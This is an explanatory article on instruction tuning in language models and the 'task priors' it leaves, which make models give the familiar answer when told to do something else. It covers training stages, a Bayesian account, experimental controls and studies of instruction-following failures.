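# Instruction tuning and the learned priors it leaves in language models

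## How a language model is trained to follow instructions

Instruction tuning is a stage in training a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers start with a model that can continue any piece of text and train it further on many requests paired with good responses. Afterwards, the model usually answers a request, where before it might only have added more text. This training can also lead the model to give a familiar response when a prompt looks like a familiar task, even if the instruction asks for something else.

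*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) tested Qwen3.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on school science questions with four options. One version of the prompt began "Answer the multiple-choice question incorrectly" and ended by asking for a single letter. Any of the three wrong options would have followed the instruction. The smaller models mostly gave the letter of the correct option, though the largest rarely did. Ignorance of the science can't explain the smaller models' answers, since a model guessing blindly would pick the correct option only about a quarter of the time. Explaining them requires knowing how a model chooses a letter.

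### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, whose *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents a family of six open models, uses a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens for all but the smallest. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, known as its logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

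p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token. Other methods draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. Experimenters often prefer greedy decoding because the same prompt then gives the same output.

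Greedy decoding can also hide a model's response to an instruction. Suppose the logits for A, B, C and D are 2, 5, 1 and 1, and B is the correct option. Ignoring all other tokens, B has a probability of about 92%. If changing "correctly" to "incorrectly" in the prompt lowers B's logit to 3 and leaves the others unchanged, B's probability drops to about 61%, but the output is still B. A model that returns the correct option may therefore have responded to the instruction, but too weakly to change its answer. Farajidizaji and Raina took the letter with the largest logit as the model's answer, so their multiple-choice scores cannot distinguish such a response from none.

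The logits depend on the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most of that training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text. At each position, the training program computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and grows as the probability shrinks. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. Pretraining for the largest *K2-Horizon* model covered 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and text in many languages.

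Pretraining produces a base model. As Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, the user enters a sequence of tokens and the model continues it. Sometimes the likely continuation of a request is an answer. But a question on a web page may just as well appear in a list of exam questions, where the likely continuation is another question.

*The Turking Test* (Efrat and Levy, 2020) found that GPT-2, a base model from OpenAI with 1.5 billion parameters, followed written instructions poorly. One task was to write the nth word of a sentence. GPT-2 got it right 2% of the time, while always writing "the" would have scored 6.4%. In 46% of cases the output repeated the sentence or the instruction. Another task used the guidelines that human workers had followed to write questions about the highlights of a news story. In a sample of 150 outputs, 24% just added more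 highlights to the list. The guidelines also ruled out questions beginning with "why" and some beginning with "how", but about half of the outputs contained at least one such question.

These scores are low even though Efrat and Levy tuned the wording of each instruction to suit the model and accepted any output whose opening part was a valid answer. GPT-2 was a weak model, and some of its errors must come from inability (finding the ninth word of a sentence takes counting). Adding another highlight to a list of highlights is a different kind of error, because it continues the text well but doesn't answer the request. Efrat and Levy thought a larger model, or one trained on instructional language, might do better, but they left open the possibility that text alone would never be enough.

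At the time, people usually got a base model to perform a task by writing a prompt with a few demonstrations, each pairing an input with the desired output, followed by a new input. For example, if a prompt contains two film reviews labeled "positive" and "negative" and then a third review, the model is likely to continue with a similar label. The parameters do not change, so the effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt. Demonstrations still work with tuned models, alone or alongside an instruction. Efrat and Levy observed that users can state in an instruction what the output must not be, but can only imply it with examples.

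### Training on requests and responses

Instruction tuning uses the same mechanism as pretraining but different text. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that chat models, like other language models, continue a sequence of tokens. A conversation therefore has to become one long sequence. A chat template does this by wrapping each message in a fixed pattern of role names and special tokens. In the Qwen3 template, described in Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us*, each message consists of a special opening token, the word "user" or "assistant", the text, and a special closing token. When it is the model's turn, the software opens an assistant message and leaves it unfinished, so that the likely continuation is a reply. Different model families use different templates, and the choice of template can affect what a model writes.

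Developers first collect pairs of instructions and responses. In a made-up example, the instruction is "Answer the multiple-choice question correctly. Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis? A. Oxygen. B. Carbon dioxide. C. Nitrogen. D. Helium. Return only one letter." The response is "B". The template turns this pair into a sequence with a user message, which contains the whole question, and an assistant message. Two tokens in the assistant message matter for training, the letter B and the special token that closes the message.

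The training program now computes the loss on the response only:

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

In this formula, x is the prompt with its template tokens, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the response. Suppose the model gives B a probability of 0.6 and then the closing token a probability of 0.9. The loss is −log 0.6 − log 0.9, or about 0.62 with natural logarithms. If training raises the two probabilities to 0.95 and 0.99, the loss falls to about 0.06.

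The slope of the loss on the letter with respect to B's logit is p(B) − 1, which is negative, and its slope with respect to any other token's logit is that token's probability, which is positive. A training step therefore tends to raise the logit of B and lower those of A, C and D, the letters that an instruction to answer incorrectly would call for. The formula doesn't specify which part of the prompt should produce this effect. It could be the word "correctly" or just the presence of a question with four lettered options.

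Leaving the prompt out of the loss is a convention, and it may not be the best choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) supports it on the grounds that the model should learn to write the assistant's reply, and that training on the user's words wastes effort and may lead the model to memorize prompts. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) tested weights for prompt tokens and response tokens from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, using five models and three datasets, and found that the standard setting of 0 for the prompt and 1 for the response never came out best.

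### Where the instructions came from

The early collections reused existing datasets. Around 2021, several groups began to rewrite benchmarks for sentiment, question answering and similar tasks as instructions. Google's FLAN put benchmark items into written templates, and tuning on the result improved a model's performance on tasks it had not been trained on. T0 took a similar approach with a broad mixture of prompted tasks. Super-NaturalInstructions followed in 2022 with written definitions for more than 1,600 tasks. Farajidizaji and Raina point out that this work mainly tested whether models could do new tasks. It largely left untested whether a model could drop the usual aim of a familiar task when told to. Benchmark templates nearly always keep the usual aim, because the datasets come with the correct answers for it.

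OpenAI trained InstructGPT, also from 2022, on requests closer to what people ask for in practice. Some contractors wrote responses to these requests, and others compared the model's outputs, which gave OpenAI a second source of training data. Because writing responses by hand is slow and expensive, developers have since used other language models to write most of them.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the complete recipe for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, so anyone can inspect a recent instruction-tuning collection. The supervised stage for the Instruct models uses about 2.15 million prompts. Some 302,000 come from WildChat, a record of real conversations between people and chatbots. Others cover mathematics, coding, safety, logic puzzles and the use of software tools. The team replaced responses from older OpenAI models with responses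 from the newer GPT-4.1. Almost 90,000 prompts come from FLAN, so a model released in 2025 was still trained on benchmark templates from 2021.

### What a recent pipeline contains

Supervised training on responses is now one stage among several. The table follows the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model from start to finish.

| Stage | Amount of data | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
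| Pretraining | up to 5.9 trillion tokens | next tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | next tokens of selected text, including instructions and reasoning |
| Long-context training | 50 billion tokens | next tokens, with many long documents |
| Instruction tuning on reasoning | 45.4 billion tokens | responses with long chains of intermediate steps |
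| Instruction tuning on direct answers | 3.4 billion tokens | responses without those steps |
| Preference training | about 260,000 prompts | pairs of better and worse responses |
| Reinforcement learning | about 172,000 prompts | scores for the model's own responses |

The two instruction-tuning stages together use less than 1% as many tokens as pretraining. The reasoning stage is included because Ettinger and colleagues found that an Instruct model scored better when it started from a checkpoint already tuned to reason at length, even though the Instruct model does not write out such reasoning itself.

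Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measured against the model as it was before this training. In many pairs, a large Qwen model wrote the chosen response and a much smaller one wrote the rejected response. The contrast between the responses was important in a test on a reasoning model, where further supervised training on the chosen responses alone cut the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while preference training on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

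In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model writes several responses to a prompt instead of copying an example response. A program scores each one, and training makes those that scored above the group's average more probable. For mathematics, the program compares the final result with a known answer, and for code it runs tests. For instruction following, it gives a response 1 if it meets every listed constraint and 0 otherwise. In the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, this stage raised the score on IFEval, a benchmark of constraints such as length and required keywords, from 75.9 to 88.2. This is a real gain in following instructions, but a model can meet a length constraint and still answer the question in the usual way. Olmo 3 is also trained on general chat at this stage, where a fixed check is rarely possible, so another language model scores the responses.

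Other developers arrange the stages differently. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained five experts by reinforcement learning, one of them to follow instructions and to decline to answer when it should. The team then merged the experts' parameters into a single model and finished with another round of supervised training.

Both pipelines also make the base model less distinct from a tuned one by training it on instruction data. Ettinger and colleagues included FLAN and other instruction data in midtraining, before releasing the base model, and formatted it as plain text without special tokens. The K2 Team went further and included conversations formatted with its chat template. A recent base model may therefore have trained on many thousands of requests paired with good responses before instruction tuning officially begins, and comparing it with its tuned version will miss whatever it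 already learned from those examples.

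## What a learned task prior is and how to recognize one

A task prior is a tuned model's tendency to perform the usual task when it gets a familiar kind of prompt, such as picking the correct answer when a question lists four lettered options. The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means the probability of a hypothesis before a particular piece of evidence comes in. Here the hypotheses are the tasks the user might want, and the evidence is the instruction.

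Let x be the input, including its layout, i the instruction and y a possible response. A task t is a rule for turning inputs into responses, such as "pick the correct option" or "pick an incorrect option". The probability of a response is then a sum over tasks:

P(y | x, i) = Σₜ P(y | x, t) P(t | x, i)

P(y | x, t) is the probability of the response if the model performs task t, so it reflects the model's ability. If the task is "pick the correct option" and the model knows the answer, nearly all of the probability falls on one letter. P(t | x, i) is the weight on task t given the input and the instruction, and the weights across tasks add up to 1. The formula assumes that the instruction affects the response only through the choice of task. This is a simplification, because an instruction can also contain facts or hints.

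Bayes' rule breaks the weight down further:

P(t | x, i) ∝ P(t | x) P(i | x, t)

P(t | x) is the task prior, the weight that input x alone gives to task t. P(i | x, t) is the probability that someone who wanted task t done on x would write instruction i.

### An example in odds

Take the question from earlier about which gas plants take in, where B is correct, and tell the model to answer incorrectly. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose the four-option layout favors "pick the correct option" over "pick an incorrect option" by 200 to 1, and the word "incorrectly" is 50 times likelier under the second task. The odds are then

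200/1 × 1/50 = 4/1

The odds still favor the familiar task by 4:1, which gives it 80% of the weight and the other task 20%. If the model performs both tasks perfectly and chooses evenly among the wrong letters, random sampling will produce B 80% of the time and A, C and D about 7% each. Greedy decoding will produce B every time, which hides the drop in the odds from 200:1 to 4:1.

Splitting the requested task's weight among three wrong letters makes this worse. If "incorrectly" were 400 times as likely under the requested task, that task would be favored 2 to 1. But each wrong letter would have 22% and B would have 33%, so greedy decoding would still return B. The word would have to be more than 600 times as likely for a wrong letter to become the most likely answer. With only two labels, such as "positive" and "negative", the weight isn't split, so a model with equally strong priors on both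 kinds of question could still fail more often on multiple choice.

An instruction can be perfectly clear to a person and still be weak evidence in this sense. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) call an instruction "unsupported" for a task if pretraining never paired the two, whatever the words mean to the user. In their theory, a single instruction contributes a fixed amount of evidence about the task, and repeating it in the prompt adds nothing, whereas each new demonstration adds evidence. If one demonstration with a wrong letter favored the requested task by 10 to 1, the odds in the example would go from 4:1 to 4:10, and B would still narrowly beat each of the other letters. A second demonstration would make the odds 4:100, and B would lose.

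### Where the Bayesian reading comes from

The formula adapts one that Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) used in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* to explain why a base model can pick up a task from a few examples. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish". They propose that each pretraining document has a hidden "concept", such as the usual order of a biography, and that predicting the next token well requires inferring it. The probability of an output is then its average probability across concepts, weighted by how probable each concept is given the prompt.

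Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough demonstrations, the model's predictions match those of the right concept. The proof applies to artificial text from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes with unobserved states, and assumes that the concepts are distinguishable and that the model fits its training text perfectly. Small models trained on such text mostly behaved as predicted. Demonstrations stopped helping when the training text had only one concept or the prompt used a concept absent from it.

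None of this involved instruction tuning, so applying it to tuned models is an extension. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024), by Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, gives some support for doing so. They trained small models on text from five artificial sources, then trained them further on one of the five. Small amounts of further training strongly changed the models' prior over sources but not their knowledge of each source. In the notation above, P(t | x) can shift while P(y | x, t) stays the same. A tuned model could therefore still be able to do what an atypical instruction asks but rarely do it.

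Larger models also spread probability over several tasks at once. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) tested GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B on prompts that mixed 20 demonstrations each of different tasks. The models gave substantial probability to the right answers for more than one task, but they favored some tasks over others despite the equal number of demonstrations. A mixture with unequal priors would produce this preference, but some of the tasks were also harder, which could contribute to it.

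A formula can describe a network's behavior even if the network computes nothing like it. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out that the proof by Xie and colleagues does not cover arbitrary prompts in natural language. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that a model does not explicitly run Bayes' rule over a written-down prior. Researchers who are free to choose the tasks and weights after the fact can also write almost any set of output probabilities as a mixture. The formula therefore explains something only if they fix the tasks beforehand and the same weights then predict what happens with new prompts.

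Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the stronger claim that in-context learning is Bayesian. Suppose a Bayesian learner sees 50 coin flips and gives a probability of heads for the next one. If it then makes up flips 51 to 99 and predicts flip 100, its average prediction over many repeats should equal the original one, because made-up flips contain no new information. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this requirement in some settings. Their predictions held steady over short runs of made-up data but drifted over longer ones. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. That seems right if "Bayesian" means exact Bayesian inference, but a task prior requires only that the usual task starts with an advantage and that evidence in the prompt can reduce it.

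Experiments on small networks have found evidence of something closer to the real computation. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences from a few known tasks, such as rolls of differently biased dice. They found one direction for each task, and the network's state was roughly a weighted average of these directions, with weights close to the correct Bayesian ones. When they overwrote the weights, the predictions moved toward what the new weights implied. They saw a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. As it read 128 statements by one fictional persona, the weight on that persona rose from a third to 0.95. However, they did not overwrite the weights in that model.

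So for large tuned models, the formula is best treated as a description. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) takes a similar approach, which cognitive scientists call rational analysis: explaining a learner's behavior as the best it can do within its computational limits.

### Other explanations for the same answer

At least five causes other than a strong task prior can make a model return the usual answer to an unusual request.

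A model may also fail because it cannot make the requested change. In base 9, 15 + 26 is 42. A model that writes 41 may have fallen back on ordinary addition, or it may be unable to carry at nine. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) addresses this by also testing whether the model can give the next integer after a base-9 number (after 18 comes 20). A model that passes has at least taken the unusual base into account. But counting is easier than adding, so passing does not prove that the model can do the sum.

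Changing the label names allows a tighter control. In *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) told models to label film reviews with the usual words, with flipped labels, or with neutral words such as "foo" for positive and "bar" for negative. Neutral and flipped labels require the same kind of substitution, but only flipped labels clash with the words' normal meanings. A model that succeeds with neutral labels but fails with flipped ones can clearly relabel. Models of up to 30 billion parameters did worse with neutral labels than with the usual ones, so some of their difficulty with flipped labels probably came from the substitution itself.

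The instruction may also be ambiguous. Tong and colleagues give the example of a speaker of Indian English who writes "please revert with the numbers", meaning "reply". A model that undoes a change has followed a different but normal meaning of "revert". Some cases are harder to spot. One of Farajidizaji and Raina's arithmetic prompts tells the model to let x be the correct answer and return 2*x, then ends with "Return only the final answer and do not explain." A reader could take "final answer" to mean x. To check, one can reword the prompt to rule out that reading, for instance by asking for "only the doubled number". If the failure goes away, the wording probably caused it. A failure caused by a task prior should persist across several clear wordings.

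Other text in the prompt can create ambiguity too. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, across 870 word pairs. For example, the model was told that "letter" stands for "mouse" and had to complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". On average, the instruction raised the probability of the redefined word from 0% to 59%. Adding an ordinary sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" made the model prefer the usual word again. That output alone would look like a failure to follow the instruction, so the right control is to remove the added sentence, which shows that the model does apply the instruction without it.

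A third possibility is that the model refuses on principle. If a multiple-choice question asks for the safe dose of a drug and the instruction is to choose a wrong option, a model may give the safe dose because its developers trained it not to give false medical advice. A tester can check this by letting the model answer in full sentences, so that it can object, and then repeating the request with a harmless question. Farajidizaji and Raina's multiple-choice scoring can't detect an objection, because it would count even a model most likely to begin with "Sorry" as having chosen a letter. Their arithmetic task avoids both problems, since the model writes out its response and doubling a number isn't dishonest.

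Remembered facts are harder to separate from task priors, because both come from training and can override the prompt. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) describes soccer shootouts with altered rules, including one in which a team scores by missing the net. A model that names the team with more hits may be trying to find the winner, as asked, but using the scoring rule it remembers. Replacing "hits" and "misses" with invented words would remove the cue for that memory. If the model then applied the stated rule, a remembered fact would explain the original error better than a task prior would.

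The reverse check keeps the familiar format but removes the need to remember facts. Some of Farajidizaji and Raina's multiple-choice questions are about a passage in the prompt, so the model can find the answer there. When told to answer incorrectly, all five models ignored the instruction more often on these questions than on the science questions. If remembered science were the cause, they should have ignored it more often on the science questions. The passages also made the prompts longer, which may have mattered.

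Finally, the model may be unable to do the original task, which can make it look as if it ignored an instruction it followed. For example, a model may have wrongly learned that plants take in oxygen for photosynthesis. When told to answer incorrectly, it avoids A, "Oxygen", and picks B, "Carbon dioxide", which is correct. A scorer would count this as a failure to follow the instruction. Asking the same question with the standard instruction exposes the error, because the model then picks A.

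Asking about the relevant facts separately can serve a similar purpose. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) described a scientist in terms that fit two people, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. Models often chose the wrong person even when they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. They had the knowledge but didn't use it, and a strong task prior would produce the same pattern.

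### The paired test

The paired test includes the check for ability. The experimenter gives a model each input twice, once with a standard instruction and once with an atypical one, and changes nothing else. Among the items the model solves under the standard instruction, the experimenter measures the share on which it gives the standard answer again under the atypical one. Farajidizaji and Raina call this share the Instruction-Following Failure Rate.

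The standard instruction and the layout point to the same task, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model relied on. The atypical instruction specifies a different task from the one the layout suggests.

Counting only solved items matters most when comparing models. Say a strong model solves 90 of 100 questions and, when told to answer incorrectly, still gives the correct answer to 45 of those 90. A weak model solves 40 and still gives the correct answer to all 40. If neither gets any other question right, the raw totals are 45 and 40, and the weak model seems to follow the instruction slightly better. The paired test gives failure rates of 50% for the strong model and 100% for the weak one.

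The filter can let lucky guesses through. With four options, a model can correctly guess the answers to about a quarter of the questions it knows nothing about. Shuffling the options and keeping only the questions it solves in every order would remove most of these. The filter may also leave very few questions when the model is weak. The 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model solved about 6% of one set of 180 arithmetic problems, so its failure rate there is based on roughly 11 problems for each wording of the instruction.

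Evaluations of agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, now use a looser version of the same idea. *MultiVerse* (2026) starts from tasks that a reference model can solve and adds instructions about how to behave. In 30.6% of failed attempts, the agent passed every check on the task and on its final response but broke an instruction. This is good evidence that agents can finish a job while disregarding how they were supposed to do it, but weaker evidence about task priors, because only the reference model was checked for whether it could solve the original tasks. For tasks with several turns, annotators kept adding instructions until the reference model failed, so the rate reflects deliberately difficult cases.

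Even a clean paired test cannot show which stage of training caused a failure. Researchers run it on a finished model, and web pages full of exam questions, benchmark templates in instruction tuning, and reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers could all have strengthened the same prior. Farajidizaji and Raina acknowledge that their metrics show when models fail but not why. To trace the failure to a stage, researchers would have to run the same prompt pairs on copies of the model saved before and after that stage.

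## How tuning ties a response to a format instead of to the instruction

Instruction tuning trains a model to lower its loss on the response, using whichever parts of the prompt help predict it. If four-option questions nearly always come with a request for the correct option, the model can predict the response from the layout without using the instruction. The less often the instruction asks for something else, the less the model gains by using it.

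### How much loss the instruction can save

Suppose a collection contains 100 four-option questions. The instruction asks for the correct option in 99 of them and for an incorrect option in one. Suppose also that the model always knows which letter is correct, so it is uncertain only about the task. If it goes by layout alone, the best it can do is give the correct letter a probability of 0.99 and split the other 0.01 evenly among the three wrong letters. Its average loss on the letter is then

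−0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln(0.01/3) ≈ 0.067 nats

A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. A model that also uses the instruction can give the correct letter a probability of 1 in the 99 ordinary cases, where its loss is zero. In the remaining case, the instruction indicates that the letter should be wrong but not which wrong letter the response contains, so the model gives each of the three a probability of 1/3 and has a loss of ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. Its average loss over the 100 prompts is 0.011 nats, which is 0.056 nats per example lower than that of a model that doesn't use the instruction.

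The entropy of the task given the layout, −0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01, gives the same figure, 0.056 nats, which is the most that using the instruction can reduce the loss. With 90 ordinary requests in 100, the limit would be 0.325 nats, and with an even split it would be 0.693. If all 100 prompts ask for the correct option, a model can reach zero loss from the layout alone, so using the instruction can't reduce it further. Benchmark templates come close to this case.

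A model may still learn the exception, even though doing so saves only 0.056 nats. On the one odd prompt, the layout-only model gives the right response a probability of about 0.0033, for a loss of 5.7 nats. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct letter's logit is −0.01 on each of the 99 ordinary prompts and +0.99 on the odd one. These slopes sum to zero, so training stops changing the effect of any feature that all 100 prompts share. The word "incorrectly" appears only in the odd prompt, so the ordinary prompts don't cancel the slope there, and training can strengthen the model's response to the word. A pretrained model already distinguishes "incorrectly" from "correctly", which should make this easier.

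When all 100 prompts agree, there is no such effect to strengthen, and more confidence in the correct letter always lowers the loss. In the odds used earlier, the 99-to-1 mixture would hold the preference created by the layout at 99:1, and a word 50 times likelier under the requested task would reduce it to about 2:1. With unanimous prompts, the preference can keep growing, so the same word makes less and less difference to the answer.

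*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) defines the problem formally for robots that act on an instruction and a camera image. Let T be the task in the instruction and Z an irrelevant visual cue. If certain tasks usually appear with certain cues in training, then T and Z have positive mutual information, I(T; Z) > 0, and the robot may learn to act on Z instead of T. To test for this, the experimenter pairs the cue for one task with the instruction for another and counts how often the robot attempts the cue's task. Giving a language model an atypical instruction in a familiar layout likewise pairs a cue for one task with the instruction for another.

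A model can also learn an exception much later in training than the rule it modifies. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tested Pythia, a family of open models, throughout pretraining on unfinished sentences that mention one name once and another twice. A typical sentence introduces Mary and John at a store and breaks off after "John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name in only 32% of prompts, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Over the same period, its loss on ordinary text kept falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

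Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the error to attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the text. Some heads copied the repeated name, and replacing their output with an average shifted the model's preference toward the correct name. A head that lowers the repeated name's score developed later in training. Moving its final parameters into early checkpoints of three models recovered 35 to 68% of those models' eventual improvement.

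This happened during pretraining, without instruction tuning, so it is only an analogy for tuned models. In most text, copying a name that has already appeared is plausibly a good guess, and having to avoid the repeated name is the exception. Average loss can therefore improve while the model gets worse at an exception, so a falling loss during instruction tuning is no evidence that the model is learning to follow atypical instructions.

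### Training with one fixed instruction

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) used a training set very close to the unanimous case. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning, the training on responses that instruction tuning uses.) They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The training set had 3,981 positions, each with a good move, and every prompt used the names "up", "down", "left" and "right" for the moves. The test prompts used new names, such as 1 for up and 2 for down.

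Both models scored zero with the new names. They could have lost track of the puzzle, or solved it but written the old names. To find out which, Lin and colleagues built a "fake" version that told the model to use numbers but accepted only the old words. They also trained versions of the models on prompts that gave the four moves new random names each time.

| Model and training | Usual names | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols | Told to use numbers, scored on old names |
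|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fixed names | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Qwen, varied names | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Llama, fixed names | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Llama, varied names | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0 |

The models trained on fixed names solved the puzzles but answered with those names instead of the ones the prompt asked for. Early in training, they had mostly used the prompt's names, but the share of such answers dropped quickly. The training therefore removed a tendency the models already had to use the names in the prompt.

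When the names are random, reading the list can lower a model's loss substantially. A model that has the right direction and the four words, but not which word means which direction, has to guess among four, for a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. That is roughly 25 times the reduction in the 99-to-1 example. The improvement with varied names fits this account well but doesn't show how the models used the list. The mappings that Lin and colleagues print always follow the order up, down, left, right, in training and at test. A model could have learned to copy the first listed word whenever the right direction was up. Shuffling the list at test time would show whether it had.

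The results of the second task were less clear-cut. In this card game, the player combines four numbers to make 24, and the training prompts always counted jacks, queens and kings as 10. When the prompt changed their value to 5 or 7, Llama's success rate fell from 0.71 to zero. It scored 0.68 when Lin and colleagues told it the new values but graded it on the old ones. Qwen's success rate fell from 0.61 to about 0.24, so it still used the instruction some of the time. Training on several values brought both models to between 0.64 and 0.72 on these tests, but it did not help when face cards counted as 12, where success was about 0.1. Weak arithmetic may well explain that failure, because the same models almost always failed when ordinary cards carried large numbers.

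Instruction tuning mixes thousands of tasks, and Sokoban is only one narrow task. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in agents that do household chores, science experiments and online shopping in simulated text environments. They tuned seven models on recorded action sequences, each with a complete task description. They then replaced the task with one that made the next recorded action wrong, while keeping the history and current scene the same. On a product page, for instance, the recorded action might be to select blue when the new task requires red.

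In most settings, the models repeated the unsuitable action more often as training went on. The same happened when Liu and colleagues trained one model on all three environments together. The models' attention to the tokens of the task description fell over the same period. Attention is weak evidence by itself, because later tokens can carry information about the task, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The swapped tasks are better evidence because they show whether changing the instruction changes the action.

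Liu and colleagues also replaced the task description with "xxxx" and gave several models the option of asking a question. GPT-5.6-Sol, a recent OpenAI model, still acted in 81% of responses in the household environment, 95% in the shop and 37% in the science environment. In the household environment, it acted 99.7% of the time when the scene suggested a definite next step and 29% when a choice was still open. The scene alone was often enough to produce an action, but because the prompt contained no task, this doesn't show that GPT-5.6-Sol would ignore a real one.

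An experiment that changed the loss gives some support for the proposed cause. Liu and colleagues added a penalty that applied when the recorded response became too predictable under a different task, compared with the model before tuning. This raised Qwen3-8B's average success on unfamiliar tasks from 42.5% to 47.6%. The alternative task had to be similar to the original. In the science environment, success rose from 25.4% to 32.3% with similar tasks but was 24.7% with randomly chosen ones. A plausible reason is that the model could already tell an unrelated task from the original.

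### Instructions that the models did not need

Earlier research had suggested that instruction-tuned models barely use their instructions. Kung and Peng (2023) tested this in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* by removing information from the instructions during training. They tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on 756 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and tested it on 119 others. Each training prompt normally contained a written definition of the task and worked examples.

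Kung and Peng cut the definitions for classification tasks down to the list of possible labels and deleted the definitions for tasks that call for free text. Models trained this way did almost as well as those trained on full definitions, whether they saw 10 or 800 training items per task. In a second experiment, they kept the definitions but gave the worked examples wrong answers in the right format. This made almost no difference up to 50 items per task, but at 200, models trained with correct examples did slightly better.

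Kung and Peng's results show that the task definition and the examples were each largely redundant given the other. They don't show that the models ignored either one, or that they learned only the format of the answer. When Kung and Peng simplified the definitions, the prompts still contained two correct examples, from which a model can often infer the task. When they corrupted the examples, the definition still described the task. A model that used both sources would also do well when one was missing.

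Kung and Peng also compared the tuned model with random guessing among the allowed labels, which scored 42.6% on the classification tasks. A model tuned on one item per task scored 43%, up from 12.8% before tuning, and the share of its answers in a valid format rose from 27% to 97%. With 200 items per task, the score reached 52%. The one-item result is good evidence that most of the early gain came from learning the format. It is weak evidence about instruction following, because a model that can't do a task will score near chance even if it understands the request.

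Results for larger models were more mixed. Tuning LLaMA-7B with simplified definitions lowered its score by about 3 points. Alpaca-7B, already tuned on 52,000 varied instructions, lost 3.4 points on classification tasks and 9.6 points on free-text tasks when Kung and Peng simplified the definitions at test time. The classification prompts still included the label list, so simplifying the definitions removed less of the necessary information than it did in free-text tasks. Kung and Peng tested no models above 7 billion parameters and none trained with human feedback, and they note that pretrained models may already understand instructions to some degree.

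*Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021) compared prompts for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some prompts described this task properly, some asked an unrelated question, such as whether the text was about sports, and some inserted an irrelevant remark. In most experiments, the models were first trained on 4 to 256 labeled items in the same prompt format. Irrelevant remarks then worked as well as proper instructions. The instructions were redundant because the models learned the task from the labels, whatever the prompt said.

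Their tests without labeled items are stronger evidence, because the instruction was not redundant. T0++, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, scored 78% with a proper instruction and 78% when the prompt instead asked "Is that grammatically correct?" between the two sentences. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered this question would have scored 52.7%. T0++ appears to have performed the task that the pair of sentences suggested. It had never trained on this task, so its tendency to compare two passages must have come from other tasks or from pretraining.

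But prompts still affected T0++. Without labeled examples, its average accuracy differed significantly between proper, misleading and irrelevant prompts. Webson and Pavlick make the same point about their models in general, since no group of prompts would have worked better than another if the models had ignored the prompt. The result for the grammar question fits a strong task prior that only some instructions can shift.

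### Wordings that work like labels

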